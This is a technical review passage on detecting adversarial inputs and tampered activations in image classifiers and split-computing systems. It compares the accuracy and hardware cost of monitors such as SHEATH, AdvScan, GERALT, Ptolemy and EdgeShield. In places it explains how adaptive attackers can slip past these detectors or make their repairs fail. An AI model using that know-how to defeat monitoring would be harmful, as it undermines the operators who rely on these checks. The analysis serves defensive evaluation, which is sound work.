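One detector from 2021 had an error rate of 5% on clean CIFAR-10 images, missed at most 19% of attacks, and had a false-positive rate of at most 20%. These rates give a robust accuracy of at least 56% for changes of up to 4.0 in overall size. If the detector were that accurate against every attack, a slow classifier could achieve the same accuracy for changes of up to 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of achieved 10%.

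For 12 of the 14 detectors he examined, the published results implied a classifier far more robust than the best at the time. The results for the Mahalanobis monitor by Kimin Lee and colleagues, for example, implied a robust accuracy of 81%, while the best classifier achieved 59%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks. The comparison doesn't prove that the detectors would fail against a better attack, because slow classifiers might be much more robust than fast ones. But such results imply a breakthrough in classification, so they need correspondingly strong evidence.

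A mathematical proof of a detector's robustness makes it harder for a weak test to inflate the result. One detector with such a proof had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255. The best comparable classifier had 39% for changes half as large, which is close to what the reduction predicts.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, show what such guarantees can cost when the protected model is an ordinary network. Their method uses the margin, the gap between the network's highest and second-highest class scores. The attacker must first use up the clean image's margin before the prediction changes, and only what remains of the permitted change can build up a margin for the wrong class. If M is a limit calculated from the permitted change and the network's sensitivity,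 then

margin after a successful attack ≤ M − margin of the clean image

If M is 5 and the clean margin is 3, the attacked image has a margin of at most 2. The monitor has no access to the clean margin, so to guarantee catching every attack it would have to flag all images with a margin of up to 5, including the clean version of this image.

For ordinary networks, the provable value of M is too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the network's sensitivity separately for each image. On a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, their detectors caught every tested attack within the limit, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of these attacks. At an overall limit of 0.5, one version flagged 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training lowered this to 32.2%, but it changes the protected model's weights. Tramèr's reduction helps explain how a detector with so many false alarms can catch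 every attack. A system that rejects 93.6% of clean images has a robust accuracy of at most 6.4%, so it doesn't imply a good classifier. At a limit of 0.1, a detector for a vision transformer caught every attack while flagging only 3.6% of clean images.

### Where the reduction applies

The reduction requires a measure of distance in which two changes of at most ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual limits on pixel changes meet this condition, but the size of an adversarial patch does not. A small patch in the top-left corner and another in the bottom-right combine into a change that no single small patch could make. The proof therefore doesn't cover patch detectors such as EdgeShield, though they may still fail against an adaptive attacker.

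Tramèr's argument is about doctored inputs, but the inputs need not be images. A server that receives only activations can treat them as its input, so the argument should also apply to a monitor at a split point if the attacker can make only changes of limited size. An attacker who can replace all the activations has no such limit, which makes the monitor's task harder.

The reduction does not limit checks that compare an untrusted layer's output with a calculation on a trusted input. In Tramèr's proof, the detector receives only the possibly altered image. A machine that recomputes a layer also has the true input hᵢ₋₁, and with exact arithmetic it accepts only one output, fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁). Searching for an accepted output would mean computing the layer correctly, so the resulting classifier would be no improvement on the ordinary network running on the true input.

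Freivalds' check and SHEATH can work even when the attacker knows the method, as long as Freivalds' random vector and SHEATH's choice of filters stay secret. They still can't detect a doctored input or a change within the tolerance for rounding.

### What an evaluation should report

A useful evaluation states what the attacker knows, what they can change, and when they can act. The adaptive test of VFLIP, for instance, covered only an attacker who interferes with training. If the defence depends on a secret, the evaluation should also measure what happens when the attacker learns part or all of it, as Kaul and colleagues did. It should test more than one kind of change, since the verifier's detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 38.8% to 2.7% when the limit was on the change's overall size. *NeuroTrace* (2026) adds that good results on attacks included in a detector's training data do not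 show that the detector can catch other kinds.

The attacks must also succeed against the protected model, because flagging harmless changes does not protect it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far counted only attacked images that the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class and checked that each change was within the limit.

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Accuracy alone is ambiguous. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, accuracy is 60% both for a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms and for one that catches every attack but flags 80% of clean images.

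AUROC can also be misleading. In the test with an overall limit on CIFAR-10, the verifier's AUROC was 0.645, above the 0.5 expected from guessing, yet at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images it caught only 2.7% of attacked ones, fewer than random flagging would have. The GraphRectify detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far adapted to new networks had an average AUROC of 0.877 under adaptive attacks, but its detection accuracy at the threshold they used was only 70.8%.

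If a system repairs activations instead of rejecting them, the most important figure is how often its final answer is correct. Let d be the share of attacked inferences that the monitor flags, r the accuracy after repair, and u the accuracy on attacked inferences that the monitor misses. Then

accuracy under attack = d·r + (1 − d)·u

The detection rate, the accuracy after repair and the accuracy on undetected cases must all come from the same attack. SHEATH's accuracy of 97.55% on EdgeCNN came from attacks that changed many of a layer's values, which the monitor nearly always caught. When SHEATH checks five randomly chosen filters, it has only a 7.8% chance of detecting an attacker who alters a single feature map. If repair worked as well as before and the network classified 40% of the undetected cases correctly, the system's accuracy would be 0.078 × 97.55% + 0.922 × 40%, or about 44%. The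 evaluation should also report accuracy on clean inputs with the monitor running, because a false alarm can replace correct activations with worse ones.

An attacker can defeat a monitor with repair either by avoiding the alarm or by setting it off and making the repair fail. Suppose one attack gets past the monitor and causes an error in 30 of 100 cases, and another sets off the alarm but leaves a wrong answer after repair in 30 other cases. Separate tests would each give an accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who chose the better attack for each case would reduce it to 40%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring each image by the most damaging attack on it. A test should also include attacks designed against both parts at once, since these might succeed where neither separate attack does.

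## What detection and recovery cost on constrained hardware

A monitor runs on every inference, but recovery only needs to run after an alarm. The average overhead of a defence that does both therefore depends on how often the monitor raises an alarm.

### Average time and the share of inferences flagged

Let t_d be the time that detection takes, t_m the time that recovery takes, and f the share of inferences that the monitor flags. The average time added to an inference is

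T = t_d + f·t_m

Flagged inferences include both true and false alarms. If an attacker tampers with a share α of all inferences, and the monitor has a detection rate d and a false-positive rate p, then

f = α·d + (1 − α)·p

For SHEATH, which recomputes a few of a layer's filters and predicts the other maps if they don't match, Asif and colleagues report 0.2033 seconds for detection and 0.4632 seconds for recovery. Duplicating the whole layer on a trusted node took 0.2784 seconds. Duplication produces the correct maps every time, so it needs no recovery step. SHEATH is faster on average only if

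0.2033 + 0.4632·f < 0.2784

which means that f must be below about 16%.

SHEATH's detection step took 73% as long as running the whole Conv3 layer, so even if the monitor never raises an alarm, SHEATH saves only 27% of the time that duplication takes. Five of Conv3's 64 filters account for 8% of the layer's computation, so if the check used about five filters, most of its time probably went to other work, such as starting the calculation and comparing the maps.

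A device with a strict deadline must meet it even in the slowest case, not just on average. When it raises an alarm, SHEATH takes 0.6665 seconds, which is 2.4 times as long as duplication, although Asif and colleagues call it slightly higher. An attacker could more than triple the time SHEATH adds by tampering with every inference, even if every repair succeeded. Duplication takes the same time whether or not there is an attack, and Asif and colleagues accept that it may be preferable where attacks are frequent.

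### When to predict maps instead of recomputing them

SHEATH's recovery takes 66% longer than recomputing the layer and, on EdgeCNN, leaves accuracy 1.32 percentage points lower. A trusted node that holds all the layer's weights should therefore keep SHEATH's check but recompute the layer when the check raises an alarm. At an alarm rate of f, the average added time would be 0.2033 + 0.2784·f, which is lower than SHEATH's if there are any alarms and lower than duplication's when f is below 27%. The recomputed maps would also be exact.

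Prediction makes sense if the trusted node isn't allowed to hold the remaining weights, for example because the model's owner doesn't want any other device to have a complete layer. A shortage of memory is a weaker reason to use prediction, because the recovery module probably has at least as many weights as the filters it replaces.

A node without room to store the weights could also download them after an alarm. If Conv3's filters are 3 × 3, the 59 missing ones contain 16,992 weights, or about 66 KiB in 32-bit format. Recomputing the layer is 0.185 seconds faster than predicting the maps, which is enough time to download the weights at about 3 megabits per second. On a faster link, downloading and recomputing would be faster than prediction. Prediction would still be useful where the weights are confidential or no trusted device can supply them in time.

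Asif and colleagues' memory figures don't help with this choice. They report 0.015625 MB for recovery and zero for both detection and duplication. A second copy of a layer must take up some memory, so their measurement probably missed memory the program had already reserved.

### Two sets of timings that do not match

In a separate test, Asif and colleagues measured how much longer whole networks took to run with detection. Detection added 1.7 milliseconds to LeNet's 0.908 seconds, 1.87 milliseconds to EdgeCNN's 2.06 seconds, and 153 milliseconds to MiniVGGNet's 5.273 seconds. The description of SHEATH's overhead as minimal is based on the first two figures.

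These figures are hard to reconcile with a detection time of 0.2033 seconds, which is 109 times the increase measured on EdgeCNN. Adding 0.2033 seconds to EdgeCNN's running time would give 2.26 seconds, not 2.062. Recovery also took between 5.9 and 15.4 milliseconds on MiniVGGNet and VGG10, but 463 milliseconds in the comparison with duplication.

Asif and colleagues do not explain the differences. The tests may have used different numbers of images, since 2.06 seconds is a long time for a laptop to classify one handwritten digit with such a small network. PseudoNet could also have run at the same time as the untrusted layer, because both use the same input, in which case only the comparison would have added to the inference time.

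Whether SHEATH is faster than duplication depends on which timings are used. If detection took 1.87 milliseconds and the other two times stayed the same, SHEATH would be faster as long as it flagged less than 60% of inferences. If recovery also took only 15.4 milliseconds, SHEATH would be faster even if it flagged every inference. But times from separate tests may not be comparable, and only the set of timings that gives 16% includes detection, recovery and duplication. An operator would have to time all three on the actual device, with the same network and number of images.

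### Accuracy of the whole system

The formula for accuracy under attack in the previous section leaves out clean inferences, which a false alarm can make worse. With c as the protected model's accuracy on clean activations, and r (accuracy after recovery) and u (accuracy on missed tampering) as before, the accuracy of the whole system is

A = (1 − α)·[(1 − p)·c + p·r] + α·[d·r + (1 − d)·u]

Suppose an attacker tampers with 10% of EdgeCNN's inferences, and the monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. From the noise test, c is 98.87%, r is 97.55% and u is 18.43%. The two parts are then

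- clean inferences: 0.9 × (0.98 × 98.87% + 0.02 × 97.55%) = 88.96%
- tampered inferences: 0.1 × (0.95 × 97.55% + 0.05 × 18.43%) = 9.36%

The total is 98.32%. The monitor flags 11.3% of inferences, so SHEATH adds 0.256 seconds on average. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Defence | Average added time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.83% |
| Check, then predict the missing maps after an alarm | 0.256 s | 98.32% |
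| Check, then recompute the layer after an alarm | 0.235 s | 98.47% |
| Always duplicate the layer | 0.278 s | 98.87% |

In this example, duplication takes 9% longer than SHEATH and avoids about a third of the errors that SHEATH leaves. The result is sensitive to u. Tampering that SHEATH misses usually affects only a few maps and may do less damage than the noise test did. However, a careful attacker could choose the few maps that matter most.

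### When attacks are rare

If almost no inferences are tampered with, f is nearly equal to the false-positive rate. The table covers a million inferences, of which an attacker has tampered with 1,000, and uses the rates for the autoencoder baseline that Yousefi and Debroy tested. That baseline had a detection rate of 94.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.4% on a clean channel, and a detection rate of 95.8% and a false-positive rate of 30.1% on a noisy one.

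| | Clean channel | Noisy channel |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered inferences flagged | 945 | 958 |
| Tampered inferences missed | 55 | 42 |
| Clean inferences flagged | 3,996 | 300,699 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 19% | 0.3% |

The monitor catches slightly more attacks on the noisy channel, but an operator would have to investigate 315 alarms there to find each attack, compared with about five on the clean channel.

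Yousefi and Debroy intend the server to block flagged activations, partly to avoid wasting computation on malicious data. When attacks are this rare, blocking them barely reduces the server's work. On the noisy channel, the baseline monitor would reduce that work by 30%, but almost entirely by refusing legitimate requests.

Repairing flagged activations does less harm than blocking them, but it can still make the system less accurate overall. Suppose a monitor with the noisy-channel rates triggered SHEATH's recovery on EdgeCNN, and an attacker tampered with one inference in 1,000. Accuracy would be 98.47%, compared with 98.79% without a defence. Recovery would correct most of the tampered inferences, but the 300,699 unnecessary repairs per million inferences would introduce more errors than it corrected. Recovery would improve average accuracy only if the attacker tampered with more than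 about one inference in 190. With a false-positive rate of 2% and a detection rate of 95%, that threshold would fall to about one in 2,800.

Average accuracy counts all errors equally, so an operator might still accept a small loss of accuracy to prevent an attacker from choosing a particular wrong answer. Recomputing the layer after an alarm avoids this trade-off, because a false alarm then adds time without reducing accuracy. At a false-positive rate of 30.1%, though, duplicating every layer would be faster than either form of recovery.

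### Measurements on microcontrollers

In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) measured the overhead of a monitor on two microcontrollers, the small processors found in sensors and appliances. The monitor looks for doctored inputs by recording the chip's power draw, which varies slightly with the numbers the chip is processing. It doesn't need access to the network's weights or activations.

1. Before the device goes into service, its owner runs about 100 clean inputs from each class and records the power drawn during the network's last layer. A resistor in the supply line makes this possible.
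2. One recording from each class becomes that class's template. AdvScan calculates how closely each of the others correlates with it, which gives the normal range of similarity.
3. For a new input, AdvScan makes one recording, filters out noise, and compares it with the template for the predicted class.
4. It raises an alarm if a clean input would be expected to differ this much from the average in fewer than one case in 100,000.

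In 318,400 tests with clean and attacked inputs, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. With a threshold set for one false alarm per 100,000 clean inputs, 99% of its alarms would be correct even if only one input in 1,000 were attacked. But setting that threshold requires assuming that similarities follow a normal distribution, and 100 recordings per class are too few to establish how often clean inputs produce values extreme enough to trigger an alarm. Paul and Zuzak add that ageing, faults or a change to the model can alter the power pattern, so the owner may need to make new recordings from time to time.

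Another test used an attacker who knew the threshold and weakened each attack until it no longer triggered the alarm. In 500 trials per attack method, no input both escaped detection and caused a wrong answer. The attacker did not search for changes that would imitate the power pattern of the wrong class, so a better attack might succeed.

One inference took 0.96 milliseconds. Recording the power took about as long and happened at the same time, and the analysis took another 1.65 milliseconds. The total was about 2.6 milliseconds, about 170% longer than an unprotected inference. The percentage would be lower for a slower network, because the analysis time depends on the length of the recording. The same analysis would add less than 2% to a 100-millisecond inference.

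It is unclear whether the detection results apply to the version that runs entirely on the microcontroller. AdvScan's filter keeps only frequencies close to 26.25 MHz, and capturing such a signal directly requires at least 52.5 million samples per second. The external converter that Paul and Zuzak used takes 105 million, but the converters built into the two chips take only about five million. Paul and Zuzak do not explain how the microcontroller-only version obtains the same signal.

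### Reusing the detector's work

Running a detection network alongside the classifier takes about twice the computation of a normal inference. To reduce this overhead, *GERALT* (Chen and Ray, 2023) lets the classifier reuse calculations that the detector has already made. It builds on Feature Squeezing, a method that classifies simplified copies of an image and checks whether the predictions agree.

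GERALT uses three copies of a small network, SqueezeNet, for detection. It then passes activations from the middle of SqueezeNet to a later layer of AlexNet, the classifier, so that AlexNet skips its early layers. On traffic signs, the combined network classified 94.70% of images correctly, compared with 93.63% for AlexNet alone. Resizing SqueezeNet's feature maps to fit AlexNet gave at most 76.57% on its own, so Chen and Ray changed SqueezeNet's structure. The detector caught 94.8% of attacks made with DeepFool.

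Chen and Ray built GERALT on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. It ran more than three times as fast as two existing hardware designs, but those designs also performed both detection and classification, so the comparison doesn't show how much overhead detection adds. GERALT also replaces part of the model it protects, so adding it to an existing classifier would change how that classifier works.

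### Comparing the reported costs

The next table includes EdgeShield, which looks for a peak in the first layers of a network, and Ptolemy, which follows the neurons that contribute most to a prediction.

| Method | Hardware | Baseline | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHEATH | Laptop simulating several devices | Duplicating the layer | Running time | 0.73 times as long without an alarm, 2.4 times with one |
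| Three-class classifier, three maps | None (calculated) | Split ResNet-50 without a monitor | Number of operations | 31.07% more |
| Ptolemy, fastest version | Simulated accelerator chip | The same network without detection | Time and energy | AlexNet: 2.1% more time, 16% more energy. ResNet18: 2.1 times the time |
| EdgeShield, two layers of VGG-16 | Graphics card, desktop processor, Apple M2 | The whole of VGG-16 | Time of the monitor alone | 37%, 16% and 26% of the baseline |
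| GERALT | FPGA board | Other accelerators running detection and classification | Running time | More than three times as fast |
| AdvScan, on the chip | Two microcontrollers | Inference without monitoring | Running time | 1.64 ms more, on top of 0.96 ms |

Only AdvScan's figures come from the kind of small device that most of these methods are meant for. EdgeShield and GERALT ran on much more powerful machines. Ptolemy's results come from a simulation based on a detailed circuit design for a chip that nobody had built. They also date from 2020, when AlexNet was already an old network.

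The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because each has a different baseline. Zhong and colleagues report that EdgeShield is 2.46 to 30.04 times as fast as the full network. But an operator who wants to protect that network still has to run it, so the time the monitor adds matters more. The largest speed-up is also due in large part to a slow baseline. On the Apple M2, the full MobileNet-V2 took 153.87 milliseconds, longer than VGG-16's 98.79, although MobileNet is designed to need far less computation.

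The 31.07% overhead that Esposito and colleagues report for their classifier of clean, faulty and attacked feature maps may be much too high. The classifier's first layer has 128 neurons. Even if each of the three input maps were as large as a standard 224 × 224 image, this layer would need about 19 million multiplications, while ResNet-50 needs roughly four billion. The classifier should therefore add about 0.5% at most. Also, with an 80-neuron first layer, the reported overhead rises only from 26.59% for one map to 34.52% for 12, although the input is 12 times as large. The calculation may include other steps or use a smaller baseline than the whole network.

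On the same basis, Esposito and colleagues report an overhead of less than 0.25% for the simple statistical fault detector and 178% to 185% for the Mahalanobis monitor. The ranking of the three is probably more reliable than the percentages.

Ptolemy's overhead depends heavily on the version and the network. The most accurate version took 12.3 times as long as normal inference on AlexNet and 195 times as long on ResNet18, which has more layers and more important neurons to trace. Gan and colleagues reduced this overhead with extra circuits that increase the chip's area by 5.2%. Without those circuits, the basic method, run in software, took 15.4 times as long as inference on AlexNet and 50.7 times as long on ResNet50, so an operator with an ordinary processor is unlikely to get an overhead of 2.1%.

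Detection can also increase energy use much more than running time. Ptolemy's fastest version examines one layer while the chip calculates the next, which avoids most of the delay but still uses energy. On a chip that calculates with 8-bit numbers, it added the same 2.1% to AlexNet's running time but 33% to its energy use. On a battery-powered device, the extra energy use may matter more than the delay.

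### Ways to reduce the cost

Monitoring fewer layers can make detection much faster. The most accurate version of Ptolemy took 12.3 times as long as inference when it examined all of AlexNet's layers, but 1.1 times as long when it examined only the last three, with almost no loss of accuracy. For the fastest version, skipping layers reduced energy use by 8.4% but saved no time, because the work was already running in parallel.

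Monitoring the first layers also lets the device stop before it runs the rest of the network or transmits anything. EdgeShield's camera does this, but when attacks are rare, it stops only about one image in 20, nearly always by mistake. The better reason to monitor early is therefore that running two layers takes few resources. Some signals, however, appear only at the end. In the tests by Paul and Zuzak, the last layer's power pattern was the most sensitive to attacks, but the device has finished the inference by then.

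**Running recovery only after an alarm.** If SHEATH flags 1% of inferences, it adds an average of 0.208 seconds, compared with 0.667 seconds if it ran recovery every time. But a monitor reduces the total cost only if

t_d < (1 − f)·t_m

When a repair takes very little computation, checking whether it is needed can take longer than doing it. Clipping activations to their normal range added only about 0.53% to the computation in Ranger's tests, so it makes sense to clip every time. Regenerating feature maps with a trained module takes more computation and slightly lowers accuracy on clean images, so it could be worth using a reliable monitor to decide when to do it.

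**Placing the monitor on the server.** In split computing, the device already sends its activations to a server, which can inspect them without adding work for the device. The server can run the monitor before its part of the network or at the same time. Running the monitor first delays every answer but avoids processing flagged activations. Running both together, as Esposito and colleagues propose, adds little delay if the server has spare capacity. At the clean-channel rates above, the baseline monitor would flag about 0.5% of inferences, so running it first would save the server only about that share of its work on the network. At those rates, running both together is usually better.

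Moving the monitor off the device is less attractive when the data would otherwise stay there. Paul and Zuzak calculated that sending one 10-kilobyte power recording to a second microcontroller would take 10 milliseconds over the fastest of three common connections and 868 milliseconds over the slowest. Analysing it on the original chip took 1.65 milliseconds. The second microcontroller could check recordings in the background without delaying the network's answers, but the device might then act on a wrong answer before the alarm. Even over the fastest connection, it could check only about one inference in ten if the network ran continuously.
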